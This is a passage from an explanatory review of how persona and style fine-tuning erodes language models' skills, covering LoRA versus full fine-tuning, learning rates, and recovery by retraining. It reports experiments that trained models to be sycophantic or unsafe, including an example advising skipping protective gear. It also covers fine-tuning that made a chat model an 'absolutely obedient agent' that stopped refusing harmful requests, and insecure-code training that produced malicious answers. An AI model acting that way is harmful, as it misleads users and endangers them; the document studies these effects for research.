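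The bracket shrinks as $P$ or $N$ grows, so forgetting increases quickly at first and then more slowly. He concludes that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't avoid forgetting, because models that learn the new data equally well forget about the same amount.

Kalajdzievski's result seems to contradict that of Rofin and colleagues, who found different amounts of forgetting at the same loss. The results probably differ because Kalajdzievski varied the rank and the number of updates, while Rofin and colleagues varied the learning rate. Training for longer moves a model along Kalajdzievski's line relating forgetting to loss, but a smaller learning rate may reduce forgetting at the same loss.

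In his runs too, many answers changed while average accuracy stayed fairly steady. After 200 updates on the instructions, accuracy on ARC fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions.

A newer law separates fresh data from repetition. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fully fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, books and code, none of it persona data. They used between 300,000 and 30 million different tokens, a range that probably covers most of the persona datasets above. The loss on the original pretraining text after fine-tuning followed

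$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{pt}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is now the model size, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text.

With ten times as many unique tokens, the middle term grows by a factor of 1.3 for Wikipedia, 1.5 for emails and 3 for books. Replacing 1% of the email data with pretraining text cuts the term by a factor of 3.6. Persona developers rarely have the original pretraining data, but they can mix in ordinary text or conversations, as Lu and colleagues did.

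Models forgot more when fine-tuned on more data, but this doesn't necessarily favour small datasets. Bethune and colleagues measured each model at the point where it did best on unseen examples of the kind of text it was fine-tuned on. A larger dataset takes longer to memorise, so the models with more data had probably trained for longer, and they had also learned more.

Repeating the same examples has a different effect. In the same experiments, the loss on the training examples fell toward zero as the model memorised them, while the loss on unseen examples fell and then rose. The loss on pretraining text rose throughout, so after that turning point, further passes made the model worse at both the new task and the old ones. In *Minifinetuning* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on 500 medical samples took only a few hundred updates to make a 270-million-parameter model worse on new medical text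 than it had been at the start. A larger model might take longer to get worse, but many character datasets have only one or two thousand scenes, and Shao and colleagues deliberately trained on theirs for up to ten epochs.

Adding a third epoch seems to have a milder effect than raising the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), which studies new tasks rather than personas, reports that three epochs were slightly better for the new task than two at the same learning rate. The extra epoch at a low rate still didn't fully match the gains from a higher rate. Above a critical rate, old skills collapsed, even in larger models. Most of the fall was in tests that require the model to write an answer, such as code, maths and instruction following. Multiple-choice tests, on which several persona studies rely, could therefore miss much of the harm from a rate that is too high.

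### Varying the settings on persona data

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied these settings on persona data, but they measured how far a persona spreads, not which skills the model loses. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be either unsafe or sycophantic on one subject, then checked whether the same behavior appeared on others. In one training example, the unsafe persona tells a novice skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear.

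They tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01. On the largest model they also varied the number of examples from 2,048 to 6,144, the epochs from one to three, the batch size and the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. A judge model then counted how often each trained model showed the persona. The rates on the training subject and on another subject were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{trained}})$$

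The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In an invented example with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that shows the persona in 84% of its medical answers would show it in about 62% of its cooking answers. If it showed the persona in only 16% of its medical answers, the figure for cooking would be about 10%.

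When training could change every layer, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line for each pair of subjects, relating the persona's strength on its own subject to its spread to the other. Changing the learning rate, duration or weight decay mostly moved a model along that line, so gentler training settings reduced the spread mainly by teaching the persona less well. The researchers had to choose which layers to train to change the line itself. Training only the last three layers made the unsafe persona spread less for the same strength on its own subject, but sycophancy spread almost completely either way.

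Spread is the goal for someone who wants a captain persona to sound like a captain on every topic. The study doesn't measure how well a model with that persona would do at algebra. Mukherjee and colleagues also excluded an evaluation if at least a quarter of the answers were incoherent, which leaves out the runs where damage would be easiest to see. Running GSM8K and HumanEval on the same models would show whether skills fall along a similar line as the persona gets stronger, or whether some learning rates produce the same persona with less loss of skill.

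### When the style is learned and when the losses set in

If a model picks up a style early and loses skills gradually, a developer can stop training after it has learned the style but before it loses much skill. Models do seem to pick up style early. In the warmth study, the answers barely got warmer after the second of ten epochs, by which point training had covered about 7,300 answers, counting repeats.

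The second half is uncertain. On Kalajdzievski's line, forgetting grows as long as the fine-tuning loss falls. The loss on a small dataset can keep falling long after the tone has settled, as the model memorises individual answers. If that happens, eight more epochs of warmth training would weaken the model's skills without making it warmer. His pessimism about early stopping doesn't apply here, because the developer wants a tone, not the lowest possible loss.

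Rofin and colleagues found that, on one of their two datasets, scores on the old tests dropped quickly at the start of training and then stayed roughly level. That dataset was Tülu 3, a broad collection of instructions. If persona training follows the same pattern, most of the forgetting happens before the second epoch ends, so stopping there would prevent little of it, and a lower learning rate would help more.

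There appear to be no published skill scores from successive checkpoints of a persona run, so nobody can say which pattern applies. Testing the warm models after the first and tenth epochs as well as the second would help considerably, ideally with checkpoints from within the first epoch too. Models learn warmth faster at some learning rates than at others, so a fair comparison of learning rates would use equally warm checkpoints.

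Until someone does this, the sensible approach is to start with a low learning rate, measure the style and a few free-form skills several times per epoch, and keep the first checkpoint whose style is good enough. Training is usually stopped when the loss on unseen examples begins to rise, but that may be too late, because the model can learn the style well before then.

Kuaishou's LoRA models learned the dialogue format but few facts about the fictional world, so a character with its own world needs longer training. If training stops as soon as the character's voice sounds right, the model might still be unable to give basic facts, such as the name of a captain's ship.

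## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Many developers choose LoRA partly because they expect it to preserve a model's existing skills. In the usual comparisons, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it often learns less too. Studies that compare the two methods when both have learned the same amount disagree about whether LoRA still forgets less, and none of these studies trained a model on a persona.

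### Where the belief comes from

*Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026), which covers two models trained on posts and dialogues from different personality types, says LoRA helps prevent catastrophic forgetting because the original weights stay frozen. This is the usual argument, but it is weak because the model's output also depends on the weights that LoRA adds and trains.

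The best-known evidence comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, not on persona data. Some runs used question-and-answer data for up to 16 epochs, and others used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They tested how well the model kept its old skills by averaging its scores on HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and WinoGrande.

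After training on coding answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on the old skills and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. But the LoRA model had also learned less, reaching 41.7% on HumanEval after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. The rank-256 version is better evidence for LoRA, because it reached 49.8% on HumanEval and still forgot less than full fine-tuning. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did not reduce forgetting in the same experiment.

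LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. After 16 epochs, LoRA at rank 256 scored 56.7% on old skills and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%. Full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better overall.

Biderman and colleagues also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of instructions and conversations that resembles persona data more than code does. On this dataset, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, GSM8K and MMLU, and it forgot less when training lasted six epochs.

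### Why a low-rank change might do less damage

Suppose $x$ is the input to one layer while the model works on an old skill. Fine-tuning changes that layer's output by $\Delta W x$, where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weight matrix. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the rise in the old skill's loss as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta W x\|^2\right]$$

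averaged over such inputs. In LoRA, $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $BA$, so an input for which $Ax = 0$ passes through the layer as before. At rank 16, in a layer with 4,096 inputs, $A$ responds to 16 directions and ignores the other 4,080. If a persona depends on directions that maths problems hardly use, LoRA could leave mathematics almost untouched.

But a low rank doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the old inputs have length 1 and point in random directions. The average then works out to

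$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta W x\|^2\right] = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{k}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$ and $k$ is the number of columns. The rank doesn't appear in the formula. A rank-1 change and a full-rank change of the same total size would do equal harm on average, although the rank-1 change would concentrate it on fewer inputs.

Doubling the size of the weight change quadruples the harm, and LoRA's changes are often smaller than those of full fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA moved a model's weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning did, though in reinforcement learning rather than SFT. By the formula, that difference alone would cut the harm by a factor of about 49. A higher learning rate, a larger $\alpha$ or longer training can remove the advantage, because LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its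 size.

Real inputs aren't random either. If maths problems and requests for comfort share some directions, and the persona's habits depend on those directions, a LoRA update could do more damage than a spread-out update of the same size. No persona study has checked which directions a persona's habits depend on.

### Comparing the methods at equal learning

A fair comparison has to consider how much each model learned. The following results are invented:

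| Run | Gain on the new task | Fall in old skills |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, at the learning rate that learns most | 20 points | 3 points |
| Full fine-tuning, at the learning rate that learns most | 25 points | 8 points |
| Full fine-tuning, at a lower learning rate | 21 points | 2 points |

The third run shows that full fine-tuning can learn slightly more than LoRA and forget less. LoRA appeared to protect old skills in the first two experiments only because the researcher compared it with a model that had learned more.

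To avoid this mistake, researchers can train models with each method at many learning rates, save several checkpoints from each run, and plot every checkpoint by how much it learned and how much it forgot. They keep only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of the same method beats on both measures. These checkpoints form the method's learning-forgetting curve, also called a Pareto frontier. One method is better if its curve shows less forgetting at every level of learning.

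In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small language model BERT learned several classification tasks in a row. It lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet its final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%), so the LoRA version must have learned less in the first place.

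### Full fine-tuning with smaller steps

Liu and colleagues drew these curves for GPT-2-small, an early, very small model, and for Llama-2-7B. They trained GPT-2 on mathematics, code or general instructions, and measured forgetting by the loss on its pretraining text. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same was true of Llama-2-7B after one epoch of training on mathematics.

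They could also reproduce the result of Biderman and colleagues by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best. Biderman and colleagues had searched many learning rates but measured forgetting only at the one where the model learned best. The two results are therefore compatible. Full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA when each uses the rate at which it learns best, but a developer can reduce that forgetting by lowering the rate.

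The choice of optimizer also mattered. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and once with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Each model had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting when they fine-tuned it with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They argue that an optimizer shapes the activity inside a model during pretraining, and that updates from the same optimizer disturb this activity less because they fit it better. AdamW, for example, produced sparser activity than Muon. They call this fit optimizer-model consistency.

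This is good evidence that LoRA isn't automatically safer, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for code. The 7-billion-parameter test used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. LoRA's clearest advantage was on code, which Liu and colleagues tested only on GPT-2. Their curves also include the best checkpoints chosen with hindsight, which a developer can't identify without testing the old skills.

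### Matching how much each model learned

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* directly compares how much LoRA and full fine-tuning forget when both learn the same amount. It sorts multiple-choice questions by whether Qwen2.5-1.5B answered them correctly, then trains the model only on the ones it got wrong. The table shows the share of wrong answers the model corrected and the share of correct answers it lost. LoRA had rank 16 and changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

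| Test | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| MedQA | 27.1% | 27.4% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 32.1% | 32.1% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.6% | 31.6% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

All of the differences in forgetting could be due to chance. But the training used plain gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling of each weight's step, and developers rarely train language models that way. With Adam, full fine-tuning learned 95.4% of the new MMLU answers and forgot 23.1% of the old ones. It learned almost four times as much as with plain gradient descent, with nearly the same forgetting. The paper has no LoRA run with Adam for comparison.

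O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the AI company Baseten, used a setup closer to ordinary practice in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on four private customer datasets with AdamW, using a learning rate suited to each method. None of the datasets is described as persona data. Across nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's loss on unseen examples in all 72 matched comparisons. The margins were small, though, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

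They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models and a smaller one for up to eight epochs and tested general instruction following with IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter models scored 78% before this training. As training continued, scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning. In one full fine-tuning run, the score fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the customers' tasks at the same number of epochs, so this is close to a comparison at equal learning. LoRA showed no protective effect against forgetting in that comparison. However, IFEval covers only one general skill, and these runs don't give a full curve of forgetting against learning.

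One result from O'Neill and colleagues may conflict with optimizer-model consistency. Fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 9 points higher on IFEval with Muon than with AdamW, at about the same quality on the customers' tasks. If Qwen3's developers pretrained it with AdamW, which is still the most common choice, Liu and colleagues would predict a higher score with AdamW. The comparison used one checkpoint per dataset for each optimizer, and the two groups measured forgetting differently, so the result doesn't clearly refute Liu and colleagues' claim.

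*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, in Llama-2-7B and other models. It therefore treats the difference as a property of LoRA and not just a result of weaker learning. It also reports that LoRA doesn't always forget less, and that some LoRA runs produced "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the trained weights that the starting model did not have. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as evidence that poorly chosen LoRA settings create these directions, which then increase forgetting.

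These studies use different models, teach different skills and measure forgetting differently, so it's hard to say which difference explains their disagreement. It's reasonable to expect that LoRA will sometimes forget less than full fine-tuning when both learn the new skill equally well, particularly on code, but a developer can't rely on this without testing it.

### LoRA compared with five similar methods

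The strongest recent result in LoRA's favor comes from a comparison with other methods that train few parameters. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with three of its variants (DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA) and two methods that rotate the existing weights (OFT and HRA). They chose a learning rate for each method separately and trained every version with three seeds. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

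In eight of the settings, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 20,000 maths or coding examples. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, and LoRA had the smallest rise in six of the eight. In the other four settings, an image generator was trained to draw a particular cat, and LoRA did best in three. These four settings provide no evidence about personas because the task didn't involve personality or manner of speech.

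The next table shows the coding results for Llama. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are tests of short Python programs.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

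PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA, and LoRA's weaker learning doesn't fully explain the difference. PiSSA did best on HumanEval+ but worst on MBPP+, where LoRA came third. The increases in loss are small, though. An increase of 0.011 makes each token about 1% less probable on average, which might not affect a test score.

The main comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA would beat it. It does give reason for caution about high learning rates. In the maths setting with the fewest trained parameters, Qwen learned best with LoRA at a high rate, but there LoRA also forgot more than any other method.

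The group also reviewed 64 papers that proposed or compared such methods. Only seven clearly tuned the learning rate for each method by testing at least three values on separate validation data. Many claims that one method forgets less than another may therefore depend on an untuned baseline.

### What rank, layers and learning rate do

In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA models trained at higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. But Liu and colleagues found that a higher-rank model could forget less than a lower-rank model that had learned the same amount. A developer who chooses a low rank, such as 8, to limit forgetting may therefore be giving up learning ability for little benefit.

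The useful rank depends on the task. On coding answers, Biderman and colleagues needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch and found that improvement leveled off at about rank 64 and that rank 32 was nearly as good. They didn't test skills in that experiment, so it shows how rank affects learning but not forgetting. A change of tone may require an even lower rank, since Kuaishou's LoRA models easily learned the dialogue format.

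Changing the rank can also change the strength of the update by accident, because LoRA multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the multiplier is 4 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 by setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank, and found this important at high ranks. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, models trained with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 had intruder dimensions at every rank.

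Fewer studies have examined the choice of which layers to train. Biderman and colleagues trained the attention layers, the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) or both. Training attention alone taught the model less code, and most of the learning came from the feed-forward layers. They don't report how this choice affected forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, LoRA on attention alone caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, so restricting training to those layers doesn't always prevent forgetting.

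LoRA usually leaves the embedding and output layers unchanged, while full fine-tuning updates both. These layers convert tokens into numbers and back again. *What Broke & Why* suggests the difference matters because these layers control much of a model's behavior at the level of vocabulary. Full fine-tuning on a persona that says "Arr" in every answer could plausibly raise that token's score directly in the output layer, while LoRA would have to produce the same effect earlier in the network. Nobody seems to have tested whether one of these changes does less harm to the model's other skills.

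Some evidence also indicates where in the weights forgetting occurs. Li and colleagues restored the strongest directions in each trained matrix to their state in the starting model. With all six methods, this reduced forgetting more than restoring the weaker directions did, but the loss of accuracy varied. For Llama trained on mathematics with LoRA, it undid about half of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by 27 points. For Qwen, accuracy fell by only 1 point. In a model trained on a persona, restoring these directions might remove the persona along with the forgetting.

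Learning rates are hard to compare across the two methods. LoRA changes $W$ only through the product $BA$, and the entries of $A$ start out small, so a step of a given size in $B$ usually changes $W$ less than the same size step applied directly to $W$. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, while full fine-tuning worked best near 0.00003, with a typical ratio of 33. Biderman and colleagues recommend LoRA rates about 10 times those for full fine-tuning, mostly between 0.00005 and 0.0005.

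If a developer switches from LoRA to full fine-tuning and keeps the same learning rate, the weight updates will therefore be far too large. The model may forget a great deal, and the developer might wrongly conclude that LoRA's low rank had been preventing this.

Kuaishou's full fine-tuning and the LoRA training of Ibrahim and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.00001, which by these ratios is a much gentler setting for LoRA. It is a hundredth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues recommend, and Ibrahim and colleagues' multiplier of 2 instead of 0.5 makes up for only part of the difference. Even with a low rank and a low learning rate, their warm Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

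### Protecting the weights that old skills depend on

Sliwa and colleagues add a penalty to LoRA to reduce forgetting. Their method, LaLoRA, first estimates how strongly the old skills depend on each number in $A$ and $B$. It then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i D_i\,(w_i - \mu_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a trained LoRA weight, $\mu_i$ is its value before training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_i$ is the estimated importance of $w_i$, calculated by squaring the gradient of the loss on examples of the old skills.

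Suppose one number has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, changing the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while changing the second by 0.1 adds 0.005. The model can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing numbers that matter little for its old skills.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 LoRA. Their old-skill score is the model's average score on WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. They tuned several methods twice, once to favor the old skills and once to favor the new one. In the table, the plain penalty treats every weight as equally important, and MIGU updates only the parts of the model with the largest outputs.

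| Method | Old skills | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favoring old skills | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, favoring the new skill | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain penalty, favoring old skills | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Plain penalty, favoring the new skill | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| MIGU, favoring old skills | 63.8% | 25.3% |

LaLoRA raised the old-skill score by 4 points with almost no loss in mathematics. Its importance estimates helped most when the penalty was strong, since the plain penalty then lost 6.4 points on GSM8K. At a weaker setting, the plain penalty did nearly as well as LaLoRA, as did MIGU. A developer could reasonably try the plain penalty first because it needs no examples of the old skills.

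The results may slightly overstate LaLoRA's benefit, because the importance estimates came from the same three datasets used for testing. But estimates based on WinoGrande or ARC alone also reduced forgetting on the other tests, and one batch of examples per dataset was enough. Sliwa and colleagues don't compare LaLoRA with full fine-tuning in their main experiments.

A developer could apply this method to a persona by estimating importance from maths and coding problems and then training the captain. Unlike skipping improbable tokens, the penalty doesn't directly suppress the captain's vocabulary, so it might protect maths and coding skills without weakening the voice. No one appears to have tried this, and it would fail if the voice and the skills depend on the same LoRA parameters.

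### Personas trained with LoRA

Most of the measured persona and style losses occurred under LoRA. They include the losses that Maiya, Shi, Lai and their colleagues found, and those in the four open models that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. These studies can't show whether full fine-tuning would have caused larger losses.

Comparisons between studies don't help much in judging whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B lost more on MMLU when Lu and colleagues fully fine-tuned it than when Maiya and colleagues used LoRA to train benign personas, but less than when Ibrahim and colleagues trained it to use a warm tone. The studies also differ in their data and starting models, so the fine-tuning method is only one possible cause of these differences.

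No published study appears to train the same persona with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and then compare general skills. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* and Mukherjee and colleagues come closest, since both cover the two methods, but neither compares them on general skills.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, show why such a comparison would need care. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, keeping the data, batch size and number of steps the same. The code is not persona data, but training on it can make a model act maliciously in ordinary conversation. After LoRA training, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the model's character more, even though its learning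 rate was half that of full fine-tuning.

The pattern depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice made the same model give misaligned answers about 19% of the time. LoRA and full fine-tuning can therefore produce different personas from the same examples, and equal training doesn't ensure that the personas are equally strong.

A useful study would train a model on the ship's captain persona with both LoRA and full fine-tuning at several learning rates, and compare GSM8K and HumanEval scores only between checkpoints that sound equally like the captain. If the LoRA checkpoints scored higher, the common belief that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning would hold for personas too.

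Whatever the answer, LoRA has a practical advantage. A developer can switch off its added weights for a request that needs careful mathematics or code, then switch them back on for conversation.

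## Whether lost skills return with light retraining

A model that fails a test after fine-tuning may still have most of the skill, and brief retraining can test this. In several experiments, retraining on a small amount of old data brought scores most of the way back, but hardly any of these experiments used persona data. For its role-playing model, Kuaishou's team trained an undamaged copy instead of repairing the damaged one, so it is not an example of this kind of recovery.

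### What a quick recovery shows

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory by how much less work he needed to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. Palit and colleagues recount that, a century later, researchers found that small neural networks also needed less training to relearn associations they had forgotten. Training those networks on unrelated associations sometimes restored forgotten ones.

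For a language model, the saving is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{retrain}}}{C_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $C$ is the number of examples or training steps needed to reach the same score. If a skill took 10,000 examples to learn and 500 to regain, the saving is 95%, which suggests that the model still had most of the skill.

A model that regains a skill from far fewer examples than it first needed may not have retained any of it. Current models learn many tasks from a few hundred examples, so 500 might have been enough to teach a model that never had the skill. If the retraining questions resemble those in the test, the model may also learn only to pass the test.

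For facts, an easy control is to retrain on half of the forgotten ones and test on the other half. Learning where one invented person was born doesn't reveal where another was born, so if the model can recall the untrained half again, it must have kept those facts.

Retraining on half of the problems and testing on the rest doesn't work as a control for a general skill such as arithmetic, because a method learned from one half also solves the other. A tester can instead give the starting model the same retraining as the persona model. Suppose the starting model scores 80% in maths, the persona model scores 70%, and retraining lifts the persona model to 78%. If the same retraining leaves the starting model at 80%, most of the loss was recoverable. If it lifts the starting model to 88%, the retraining taught both models new maths, and the gap is still 10 points.

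Testing for a lost skill with a different prompt takes even less compute than light retraining, and a prompt can't teach the model anything lasting. Palit and colleagues credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. If a prompt fails to restore a skill, retraining may still succeed.

### Ten refusals and 100,000 biographies

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" for recoverable losses of skill. In their account, a model's score on a task depends on its knowledge and on its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. New training can disrupt the alignment within a few steps while the knowledge remains.

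In an experiment close to persona training, researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the obedient model on those refusals for another ten epochs. The share rose to about 99%.

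Ten refusals are far fewer than the more than 100,000 examples that safety training typically uses, but refusing is easy to learn. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% on this test. Repeating the training on a model that had never had safety training would show how much of the recovery depended on what the obedient model had retained. The experiment also tested a habit rather than a skill such as mathematics.

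A second experiment gives better evidence that knowledge survives, though it did not involve personas. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

They then retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy taken at the end of training still scored 96%, so the model had kept nearly all of the facts. But this retraining wasn't light, since it used half of a very large dataset. The ten refusals were a much lighter repair, but that experiment lacked the good control that the biography experiment had.

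### Early losses and late losses

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tried to reverse the effects of fine-tuning with ordinary web text, which does not train the models on the test tasks. They first trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for up to ten epochs on general instructions, not persona data. They then trained each checkpoint for one epoch on about 40,000 web passages that Llama already predicted well, so that the text would contain little new information.

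Early fine-tuning checkpoints recovered to the starting model's scores on MMLU and ARC, or slightly above them. Later checkpoints improved but stayed below those scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models first lose their familiarity with plain text and only later lose knowledge.

The effects are small, with the 7B model's MMLU scores all between about 41% and 47%. Some restored checkpoints scored higher than the starting model, so the web text itself may have improved the scores. Training the starting model on the same text would help test this.

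If persona training follows the same pattern, a developer who stops after an epoch or two should be able to recover most of the lost knowledge. One who trains for ten epochs, as Shao and colleagues did for some of their historical characters, may lose some of it permanently. Part of the damage from a high learning rate may also be reversible, since Palit and colleagues found that a higher rate worsened the temporary loss of access to old facts in a small model trained on invented biographies.

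Web text is more useful for diagnosing forgetting than for repairing it, because training on it moves a chat model back toward continuing web pages instead of answering questions.

### How few examples are enough

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta tested how much old data a model needs to recover a lost skill. They trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a question-answering task, neither of which involved personas. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 98% to 51% after training on commonsense questions. Accuracy at judging whether a statement is toxic fell by 4 to 38 points, depending on which questions came next.

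They then retrained on the safety task with different amounts of its data. Just 5% of the data, about 112 examples, almost restored the original score, with only a small loss on the question-answering task.

The repair used few examples but as many training steps as before. Each run had 100 steps of 128 examples, so the model saw each of the 112 examples more than 100 times. Separately, Ung and colleagues used all of the safety data but fewer steps, and again most of the recovery came early. They didn't combine a small dataset with few steps. They also didn't train a fresh Llama 2 on the same 112 examples, which would show whether retraining restored the old skill or taught it again.

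Wang (2025) writes in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* that retraining on 50 to 100 samples for one to three epochs is often enough to restore lost skills. Wang credits this finding to Zheng and colleagues, but the figures don't match that team's main experiments, which used either ten examples for ten epochs or half of a large dataset for one epoch.

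Wang's own experiments provide little support for the claim. They test Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on sorting users' requests and newsgroup posts into categories. The proposed repair retrains only the output layer on 50 to 100 examples, for at most three epochs, and Wang reports success in 94% to 96% of cases. But the method applies this repair only when a detector has classified the loss as reversible, so the success rate doesn't apply to forgetting in general. The main evidence of quick recovery is a recovery time of 9 to 13 seconds, which depends on the hardware and doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of examples.

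Wang's experimental setup is also puzzling because it freezes the bottom 30% of a model's layers to cause spurious forgetting, while Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing the bottom layers to prevent it. A developer repairing a persona model could reasonably start with 100 examples because training on so few takes little compute, but there is no good evidence that 100 is enough.

### Replay during fine-tuning

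Replay means mixing earlier or general data into later training. A developer can use it during persona training to prevent a loss or afterward to repair one. When used during training, it adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old data. $L_{\text{replay}}$ can be the ordinary SFT loss on old text or the KL divergence from the starting model on that text. The KL version penalises any change in the model's predictions.

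If the starting model $\pi_0$ wrote the replay text $x$ itself, the two versions have the same effect on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) + \text{constant}$$

In practice, the KL version is less noisy. Suppose the starting model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%. A sampled sentence contains only one of them, and the SFT loss counts only that word as correct. The KL loss uses both probabilities every time.

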